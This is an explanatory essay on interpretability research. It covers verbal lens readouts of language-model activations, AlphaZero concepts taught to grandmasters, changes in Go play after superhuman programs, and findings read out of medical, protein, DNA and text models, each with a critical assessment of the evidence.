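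Part of speech and tense have ordinary names, but the lens does not always show them. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens readouts. When they asked what part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three places in the passage, and the model answered correctly. In another test, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" ranked low in the lens readout.

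Many of the autoencoder latents outside the J-space are also easy to describe. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give several examples, including one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and one for section headings in papers. These latents have readable labels even though their lens tokens are unrelated to the passages that activate them.

The lens also can't be used to count features that no word fits. Each of its directions belongs to a token in the model's vocabulary, so a feature without a word can show up only as a scatter of loosely related tokens, as an unintelligible readout or not at all. Even familiar concepts have this problem when they take more than one token. The lens shows "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, as two separate tokens, and "blackmail" only as "black". Some readouts made no sense to the researchers,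 who don't know whether they were noise in the method, concepts without a single-token name, or content the researchers failed to recognise.

The measured share depends on which words the method allows. In one extension, the researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe activations in short phrases, each of which a second model converts into a direction. These phrases explained 31% of the variance after the researchers rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally. Because of the rescaling, the 31% can't be compared with the earlier 10%. But adding phrases can only increase what the lens can express, so a low share for single tokens isn't an upper limit on what language can describe.

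A token's presence in the readout also doesn't guarantee that the word captures the concept. The researchers swapped lens directions in prompts that asked for facts about countries, months, animals and number words. At normal strength, the swap produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not align with the directions for the words.

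Anthropic's researchers made these measurements on the company's own models. Anthropic published a summary alongside invited commentaries from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. It also released code and a demonstration on open models so others can test the method.

### What estimate is justified

By a loose estimate, the verbal descriptions that people have written and tested cover a minority of a language model's computation. The main evidence is that running a layer from its verbal labels failed and that circuit tracing could explain only a quarter of prompts. Nobody has measured how much of the computation better descriptions could cover. No whole language model has been described as completely as the small network that added modulo 113, which has a formula, but no experiment shows that a complete description is impossible.

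A more exact figure would require deciding what to measure. The number of latents depends on the size of the autoencoder. Variance gives little weight to the J-space, which matters a great deal for reasoning. Loss recovered depends on the ablation method, and the share of prompts explained depends on how hard the prompts are. Converting one of these figures into another would require knowing how the described and undescribed parts work together, which is not yet known.

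The percentage would also depend on how long a description may be. Reading out all of the roughly 160 million weights of Pythia-160M in English would describe the whole network in words, but it wouldn't help anyone understand it. Calculating a percentage therefore requires a limit on length and a reader who has to be able to use the description. Paulo and Belrose allowed one sentence per latent and used Llama 3 8B as the reader.

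## Did AlphaZero teach grandmasters new chess concepts?

People may be able to learn a concept from examples even if nobody can put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this idea with AlphaZero and four grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025). All four players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. It is less clear whether they learned the particular concepts in the study, or whether those concepts were new to chess.

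### Starting from the lines AlphaZero rejected

AlphaZero's neural network estimates who is winning a position and which moves look promising. Its search uses these estimates to try out many sequences of moves, or lines, and chooses one. McGrath and colleagues had probed the network alone for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had listed and that explained a plan of several moves, so they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had tried and rejected.

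The researchers picked positions where two saved versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the chess rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The stronger version had presumably learned whatever made the difference late in training, and concepts learned late are more likely to be complex.

For each plan, the researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activation space by solving this problem:

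$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and a rejected line, respectively, and T is the length of the plan. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most of the entries to zero, much as the sparsity penalty does in an autoencoder.

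Suppose activations have three entries and the plan has two moves. After the first move, the chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (2, 1, 0), and after the second it is (2, 0, −3). If the chosen line must score at least 1 higher each time, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the entry that was higher at both steps. (Without some such margin, a v made entirely of zeros would satisfy the inequalities.)

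For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inequalities for lines that branch off from the plan after a move or two, which left fewer vectors that fit. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

Finding a vector this way is easy. One of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 entries, and a single plan gives far fewer inequalities than that, so some v will almost always fit. They acknowledge that many of their vectors stood for known concepts or applied to only one position, so the result depends heavily on how they filtered the vectors.

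### Two filters

The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. For each vector, the researchers searched for other positions, called prototypes, where the same inequalities held. The student was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

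The students that trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. They also improved more on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes were good training material in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the article attributes to the 20% condition.

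The second filter was meant to keep concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to represent every activation in the set.

| | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
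| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

The inputs have nearly equal ranks, so the difference at layer 19 probably isn't due to more varied boards in AlphaZero's games. The researchers took the extra 412 dimensions as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games, and searched for new concepts in these two layers.

They then scored each vector by how much better it could be rebuilt from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Let u₁, u₂, … be the main directions in each set of activations, and k the number of directions allowed:

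$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

For example, let v = (1, 1) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best copy of v is (1, 0) and the error is 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the error is 0.04, so the novelty score is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

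A concept that passes this filter is one that AlphaZero's activations show more clearly in its own games than in human games. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a new idea but doesn't establish that people don't already know it. The "human" directions come from running human games through AlphaZero's network, which learned from its own games and may encode positions like those in finer detail. Human games also record only the moves that players chose, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but reject it or rarely get the chance to use it.

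### What the grandmasters did

In their preprint, Schut and colleagues name the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The players worked at home, in three phases. In the first, each player had two hours to find the best moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they spent an hour on the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines added. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

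The preprint gave the results as percentages, which rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. The journal version also gives the counts, and the last row below totals them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

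Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of them, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. (The standard error estimates how far an average might be off by chance.) But with 11 extra correct answers across the 13 concepts, eight rises and two falls, the standard error must be at least 0.32, not 0.12, however the gains are distributed. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures. That would still be unusual by chance, but it is much weaker evidence.

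Nearly half of the gain also came from one player, who solved none of the first 12 puzzles. The other players together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39.

### One concept learned and one not

The journal article describes two puzzles for a concept on which one grandmaster went from none of four correct to two of four. In the first, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further up the board, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's chosen square. This detour draws forward one of the pawns that will shelter Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points in textbooks, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. The trade leaves White better off with Black's pawn on its new square, but it would leave White lost if the pawn were still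 on its old one.

In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn next to its own king to open up the position. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but found the pawn advance "not natural". In both puzzles, White puts its pieces on better squares and prepares an odd sacrifice that helps only much later.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues contrast this with a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero puts space ahead of material. Material is the pieces themselves, and space is the part of the board that a side controls, which gives its own pieces room to move and restricts the opponent's. Giving up pieces for space requires good judgement of how much the space is worth.

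Chess players had long known the ingredients of both concepts. Schut and colleagues say this about the first, and they write that the concepts in general often combine known ideas in ways that depart from the usual principles of human play. They conjecture that people have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions. AlphaZero places less weight on material and switches more quickly between the two sides of the board. On this account, the grandmasters may mostly have learned when to use ideas they already had. That would be valuable to a player, but it would be a new concept only in a loose sense.

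It is also unclear what a concept's puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and admit that the common element of the two puzzles is not obvious. They drew a graph of links between the concept's vector and vectors for known concepts, and found that it connects to "space" and "recapture" (capturing in return). They also point out that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept might need a new word. In the terms used so far, the concept is an unnamed feature that at least one person has partly learned to apply. Whether it was new to people depends on whether a new way of combining old ideas counts as a new idea.

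### What else could explain the improvement

The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the four grandmasters had none. They might have improved after an hour of studying AlphaZero's solutions even if the puzzles had shared no concept. The journal version acknowledges that the first phases may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, but argues that players at this level look for such moves anyway. This is true in general, but these players missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles, so they could still have learned a broad lesson such as "try the strange-looking move". The researchers could have checked this by adding puzzles to the last phase for concepts the player had not studied. If scores on those had risen just as much, the lesson would have been a general one.

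The puzzles before and after were also different. The researchers divided them at random, which prevents systematic bias, but each concept had only four puzzles per phase, so one set could still be easier by chance. If a player could solve four of a concept's eight puzzles and learned nothing between the phases, a random split would put two solvable puzzles in each phase only about half the time. The player would seem to improve about a quarter of the time and to get worse just as often. These chance differences average out over many concepts, but 13 is a small number.

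A puzzle counted as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move and, according to the preprint, gave sound reasons for it. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good one, but an equally good alternative would count as a mistake. The score therefore measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than the quality of the player's move. An independent chess engine could have rated every answer, including those marked wrong.

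A blog post on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, argues that people often know the idea behind a move but reject it because they miss something several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, White's queen sacrifice works or fails because of a single pawn, and seeing that takes a long calculation. If so, the low scores in the first phase don't show that the players lacked the concepts. Missed calculation is a weaker explanation for their improvement, because an hour of study can't have made them much better at calculating. But they may have learned which moves were worth calculating, which is closer to the conjecture about priorities than to a new concept.

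Kramnik may also have known AlphaZero better than the other players, because he co-authored McGrath and colleagues' 2022 study of it. The published scores don't identify the players, so nobody outside the team can tell whether this affected his score.

The journal version addresses some of these points by printing the counts, reporting that the split was random, discussing priming and recommending a larger study, but the study still has no control group. Schut and colleagues are right to describe the result as only a proof of concept in the article, and the human study as "preliminary" in a summary on the website of an Oxford research group.

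### Follow-ups in chess

The article's supplement contains the puzzles, so other researchers could repeat the teaching. The team says it cannot share AlphaZero's code or the games it used, so anyone repeating the search for concepts would need another program, such as Leela Chess Zero, which is openly available and built on the same design. The players' individual answers are also private.

Two later studies examine related questions but don't repeat the experiment. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) analysed a chess network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien", but the low accuracy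 shows only that the chosen human concepts are hard to recover there.

The grandmaster study used only positions from standard chess. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so it seems to rely heavily on familiar patterns. Testing AlphaZero's concepts in Chess960 would show whether they are general ideas or habits tied to familiar set-ups.

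In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight language models to explain why Stockfish 18, currently the strongest chess engine, rates one move above another. Each explanation had to be a yes-or-no property of a position, written as a short program. A good property is true of positions that follow the better move and false of positions that follow the weaker one. It must also be false of "nearby negatives", positions in which the player started with the better move but later made a mistake and lost the advantage. For one pair of moves, "Black has a pawn on d6" passed the first two tests but failed the third, so it was an accidental feature of the board.

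Press and Golubev scored each property by the lowest of its three accuracies on positions the model had not seen. The models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17% when they were asked directly, and from 17% to 30% when each model first built up a stock of properties and tested them on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the second in 60% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the players may have had no real preference. Even good language models have trouble putting into words what makes an engine's move better.

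The study didn't test whether the properties match the engine's own reasoning, and it didn't try to teach the players anything. But nearby negatives would have been useful in the grandmaster study. The last phase could have included positions that looked right for AlphaZero's surprising plan but where the plan failed. Players who understood the concept would have avoided the plan in those positions, while players who had only learned to expect surprises would have played it.

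### Learning from a machine's moves alone

People can also learn from a strong program without anyone looking inside it. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. According to Press and Golubev, AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Schut and colleagues use it as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. But we can't tell from a single move what concept, if any, lay behind it. To find out, researchers would need other positions where the same idea works, and a test of whether people who have studied the move can find the idea in those positions.

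There is much better evidence about how Go players as a group changed after superhuman programs appeared. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move by using the superhuman program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017.

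After 2016–17, the players also tended to play new sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. The next table shows how the quality of these new moves changed. The figures are points on the quality score above or below the average for all other moves played before superhuman programs, adjusted for the player and the move number.

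| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before, new moves were worse on average than other moves. Afterwards, they were almost as good, with a gap of about 0.1.

Players surely memorised some of the programs' favourite openings, but that can't account for all of the gain in move quality. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of all the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% rose as well. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where memorised openings should not have helped much, because 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21. It rose too for replies to an opponent who had just played a move the program didn't recommend.

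This evidence also lacks a comparison group, because every professional lived through the same change at the same time, although the 66 years of little change beforehand make a coincidence unlikely. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to judge the moves, and it probably favours the style of play that players had been learning from similar programs. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the AI researcher Marc Lanctot credits the improvement to "the creative moves taken by superhuman AI". Shin and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the programs may have led players to explore new moves, which may have improved their decisions. The data don't identify any particular concept that players learned.

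Still, the change in Go is much larger and better documented than the one in the grandmaster study, and it came from studying programs' moves and evaluations, without access to their activations. Chess players have studied AlphaZero's published games in the same way. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described how it often pushes the pawn in front of a rook far up the board to cramp the enemy king. Grandmasters who spent an hour on ordinary AlphaZero games would probably have improved too. The study had no such group, so we can't tell how much the concept vectors added.

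## Have scientific discoveries been read out of trained models?

The grandmaster study treated AlphaZero's own moves as the correct answers. In medicine and biology, researchers can check a finding against evidence that doesn't depend on the network, such as whether a patient survived or whether a protein binds a certain molecule. This lets them test whether an unfamiliar pattern inside a network trained on such data reveals something new about the world.

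To read a discovery out of a model, someone has to examine its activations or latents, work out which property of the input they track, and learn something from that property. Many discoveries made with neural networks don't involve looking inside the network. A model that detected Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample would be useful even if nobody knew which property of the blood it relied on. Similarly, the retinal networks could tell men's eyes from women's before anyone could explain how.

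### From a feature to a finding

A feature found inside a network has to meet several further requirements before it counts as a scientific discovery. It has to predict the outcome in new cases that were not used to find it. It also has to provide information beyond the variables people already measure, because a network that predicts cancer deaths may only be detecting how advanced each tumour is. Somebody then has to confirm the effect without the network by measuring the feature directly, preferably in another team's data or in a laboratory experiment. Finally, other people have to start using it.

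Survival studies often use a Cox model to check whether a feature is a known variable in disguise. The model estimates a patient's death rate at time t from several properties at once. Here they are a new feature x (1 if present, 0 if not) and the cancer's stage s (1 for stage III, 0 for the less advanced stage II):

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x + \gamma s}$$

The death rate of stage II patients without the feature is h₀(t), and the feature's hazard ratio is e^β. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that patients with the feature die at a rate 50% higher than patients at the same stage without it. If the feature only reflected the stage, the γ term would account for the difference and the hazard ratio would be close to 1. The model adjusts only for recorded variables, so an unrecorded one could still explain the result.

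### Tumour cells next to fat

The most thoroughly tested case comes from colorectal cancer. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to predict from microscope slides which patients would die of the disease. The team developed it on 3,652 cases from the Medical University of Graz in Austria, then tested it on 1,239 other cases from the same years and 738 from later years. Its area under the curve for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 respectively, where guessing would give 0.5.

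Nine variables that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variance in the network's risk scores. To find out what explained the rest, the researchers used a second network, which judges how similar two images are. They used its activations to sort small patches of the slides into 200 clusters, then measured how much of each cluster every case contained. Those amounts explained 73% of the variance in one test group and 80% in the other. Ten of the clusters explained about 60%, and three pathologists reviewed sample patches from each. One of the ten consisted partly of out-of-focus regions, so the method can also pick up flaws in the images.

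The cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells beside fat cells, which the researchers called the tumour-adipose feature. The cluster's patches had an average risk score of 2.76, against 0.97 for the next cluster. The feature came from the activations of the image-similarity network, while the network that predicted survival contributed only its output scores. So this is a discovery from a model's internals only in a loose sense, because the researchers didn't examine the internals of the network whose predictions they wanted to explain.

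The amount of this feature in a case predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole system did, with areas under the curve of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two test groups. It still predicted survival among tumours that doctors had put in the same depth category, which suggests that it doesn't only show how deep a tumour has grown into the fat beyond the bowel wall. People could also learn to recognise the feature. Two pathologists who were shown 200 patches identified it with 87% and 90.5% accuracy, and three people who weren't pathologists did slightly better.

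*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature without any network. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on some older cases. They then examined the glass slides of 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated the feature as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread. The table shows hazard ratios adjusted for stage, with 95% confidence intervals.

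| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against less | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| One place, against none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places, against none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The researchers' main comparison, which they chose in advance, is in the first row. It was significant for death from any cause but not for death from the cancer, which killed only 36 patients. Patients with the feature in only a few places did no worse than patients without it, so a further study should set the threshold at "widespread" from the start. The hazard ratio for death from any cause in widespread cases was still 1.79 after the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, grade and several other variables, but two thirds of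 the patients had no record of an important molecular test.

The two pathologists agreed on 72% of cases when they used all four ratings, and on 90% when they only had to separate "widespread" from the other three. The corresponding kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. Published kappas for an established warning sign, cancer cells in small vessels, are only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides.

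### Pathologists had seen it too

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, found a similar marker at about the same time by looking at slides. Their marker, SARIFA, requires tumour cells to touch fat cells directly, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Of 175 published patches with the machine's feature, 117 (67%) also met the human definition. None of 125 patches without the machine's feature did.

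In most of the other 58 patches, a thin layer of tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. A few contained no tumour cells near the fat, only inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled them. Reitsam and colleagues also examined 138 cancers without direct contact. About a third of them had the machine's feature, and those patients did not do significantly worse. A group this small could easily hide a modest effect, but the result suggests that direct contact is what matters. The cluster marked the right region of the slide, but the pathologists' description was more precise.

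Evidence for the human version has since grown. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published results. Direct contact between tumour and fat cells had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer among 5,932 patients, and 1.53 for death from any cause among 4,545. Every study looked back at existing records, and some of the team had also developed the marker. The team still wants prospective studies, which follow new patients, before doctors rely on the marker for treatment decisions. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, an analysis of more than 4,000 patients, found direct contact more often in tumours that a network rated high-risk.

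### Protein models and the gaps in a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2. For each of the model's six layers, an autoencoder expanded activations with 320 entries into 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 types of label in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have reviewed.

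They scored each match by F1, as Allen did for the chess probe, but changed how they counted the cases caught, because many labels cover long stretches of a protein. One latent was active only in one type of domain, on just two of its hundreds of amino acids. It covered only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Counting a domain as caught if the latent was active anywhere in it raised the score to 1. This is a reasonable way to match narrow latents with broad labels, but the label then describes the region around the two amino acids and doesn't explain why the latent is active on them.

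By this measure, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a label, against at most 46 of the layer's original neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, hundreds of latents matched single amino acids but none matched a biological label, so the autoencoder was finding biology that the model had learned. This test distinguishes trained from randomized networks better than the label scores of Heap and colleagues, which were often similar for both.

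Swiss-Prot had labels for fewer than 20% of the latents. Some of the others may stand for unknown biology, but some may lack a label only because the list is limited, as it was for Bau and colleagues' image concepts. A language model wrote descriptions for a sample of 1,200 latents, some with Swiss-Prot matches and some without. It then used the descriptions, together with database information on each protein, to predict the latents' peak activity in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual peak activity was 0.72, and the descriptions worked about as well for latents that matched Swiss-Prot poorly. Many latents without a Swiss-Prot label can therefore be described in ordinary biological language.

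The most interesting cases are latents that are active where the Swiss-Prot database has no label. One responds to a single position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Nudix label except one, and another database, InterPro, listed the pattern for that protein. Another latent pointed to a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes, which other databases already contained. Both findings correct Swiss-Prot using facts biologists already knew. A third latent suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. That would be new information, but Simon and Zou write that it needs further validation.

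Later work has mostly extended the matching of latents to known labels. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 combines general features with features specific to one protein family, and they suggest that the method might uncover new biology. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* comes closer to an independent test. It took latents that matched known labels and counted the positions where a mutation silenced them. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory experiments, whose results the method had not used. This confirms that the latents track real properties of proteins, but biologists had already named the functions these latents represent.

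Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked Simon and Zou why they had used only the smallest version of ESM-2. Larger versions might contain more unfamiliar features.

### DNA models and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Interpretability research on DNA models has so far produced more hopes than confirmed discoveries. The interpretability company Goodfire says that researchers have begun to interpret the genome model Evo 2, and that such models may have captured relationships "beyond current human understanding", including new markers of disease. That possibility is a reason to study Evo 2, but any new finding would have to pass the same tests as the tumour-adipose feature. Goodfire also advertises leading accuracy at predicting which of 839,000 genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database, cause disease. But ClinVar already records what people believe about those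 variants, so the score measures agreement with existing knowledge.

The company's boldest claim concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-weight DNA model made by the neuroscience company Prima Mente. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, some of which carry chemical tags called methyl groups. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations for such fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease.

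Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers then looked for the properties behind the classifier's predictions. Probes showed that Pleiades' last layer contained both the length and the methylation of each fragment, but they couldn't show which of the two the classifier used. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed. Nine latents accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This was a surprise because earlier work on Alzheimer's had pointed to methylation.

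The activations represented fragment length along a U-shaped curve. Goodfire reports that the curve has a distinctive shape near 167 base pairs, the length of DNA wrapped around one spool of proteins plus a connecting piece. Goodfire describes the curvature there as a minimum in one passage of its post and a peak in another, so this part of the evidence is hard to interpret.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven summaries of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 numbers per person. They drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 numbers that were useful in at least 90 of them. They then used a simple formula based on those 11 to classify 25 people from a separate study. They did the same for methylation and for the cell types the fragments came from.

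| Properties in the formula | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the intervals are too wide to show firmly that it is better than methylation. If the 25 people were split about evenly, moving one patient's score from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the result by about 0.08. Resampling the training group does little to rule out chance patterns, since every resample draws on the same 81 people. The main evidence is therefore the separate test group, which is small.

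The formula did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it isn't picking up brain disease in general. But fragment length could differ between patients and healthy people for reasons unrelated to the disease, for example if a clinic processed their blood samples differently. Goodfire lists this as a limitation, calls the work an early proof of concept and reports that tests in larger groups are under way. Its marketing is less careful, and one company page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Another page presents Prima Mente as a customer.

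Whatever the larger tests find, this feature already had a name. Fragment length is a familiar quantity, and cancer researchers had already used patterns in it to detect disease. According to Goodfire, applying it systematically to Alzheimer's was new.

### Hypotheses about text

Latents are easiest to turn into hypotheses when the data is text, because people can read the examples. Movva and colleagues, for instance, turned latents from a text model into hypotheses about what makes readers click on headlines. Any discovery from this work would be about readers rather than the network.

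Peng and colleagues cite a study that used sparse autoencoders on records of which chatbot answers people preferred. It found that people often preferred toxic answers, which matters because companies train chatbots on such preferences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used latents to compare chatbots. One of its hypotheses was that Grok-4 asks users for more context far more often than GPT-5 does. Others were about garbled characters and the punctuation at the ends of sentences. Garbled characters may come from how someone saved the text, so a real difference between two sets of answers may not be a difference between the chatbots.

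Checking a labelled hypothesis without the network is much easier for text than in medicine, because anyone can mark which new texts fit the label. Ruling out known variables as the explanation takes more care. Suppose a site publishes 100 entertainment headlines, 80 of them questions, and 100 political headlines, 20 of them questions. Readers click on 10% of entertainment headlines and 4% of political ones, whether or not the headline is a question. Questions then have an average click rate of 8.8% and other headlines 5.2%, only because more of the questions are about entertainment. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) chooses latents that predict the outcome after accounting for variables the researcher lists, such as the topic. The method can't correct for a variable that nobody thought to list.

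Latents can also appear related to clicks by chance. If 10,000 latents have nothing to do with clicks, about 500 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends using statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once when generating hypotheses on this scale.

How much of this comes from the model is also debatable. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) argues that a common type of autoencoder is mathematically a simplified topic model, an older tool that summarises a collection of texts by its recurring themes. On that view, the latents describe the texts at least as much as they describe the network. A hypothesis about clicks could still be true, but there would be less reason to say the network had learned it.

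### How far each claim has got

The cases differ most in what happened after someone found the feature.

| Claim | Predicts in new cases | Adds to known variables | Confirmed without the network | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells near fat predict death | Yes, in 1,977 cases | Yes, after adjusting for stage and other variables | Yes, by two pathologists and by related studies of direct contact | In research |
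| Proteins with missing labels | Yes, for the underlying latents | No, other databases had them | Yes, by those databases | As database corrections, if anyone adopts them |
| New binding sites in bacterial enzymes | Not tested | Possibly | No | No |
| Fragment length reveals Alzheimer's | Weakly, in 25 people | Unclear | Partly, by a simple formula on the same 25 people | In follow-up tests |
| Text properties predict clicks | Yes | Depends on the variables listed | Yes, by marking texts directly | Researchers use the method |

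Sceptics can fairly object that the best-confirmed findings are rediscoveries. The protein labels were in other databases, and pathologists found the contact between tumour and fat without a network. The review *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* also reports a study by Kather and colleagues that linked fat tissue on slides to poor outcomes. Reitsam and colleagues see the agreement as a strength, because a feature that two methods find independently is less likely to be an artefact of either. Rediscovery is good evidence that the method works, but it does little to show that the method finds things people would otherwise miss.

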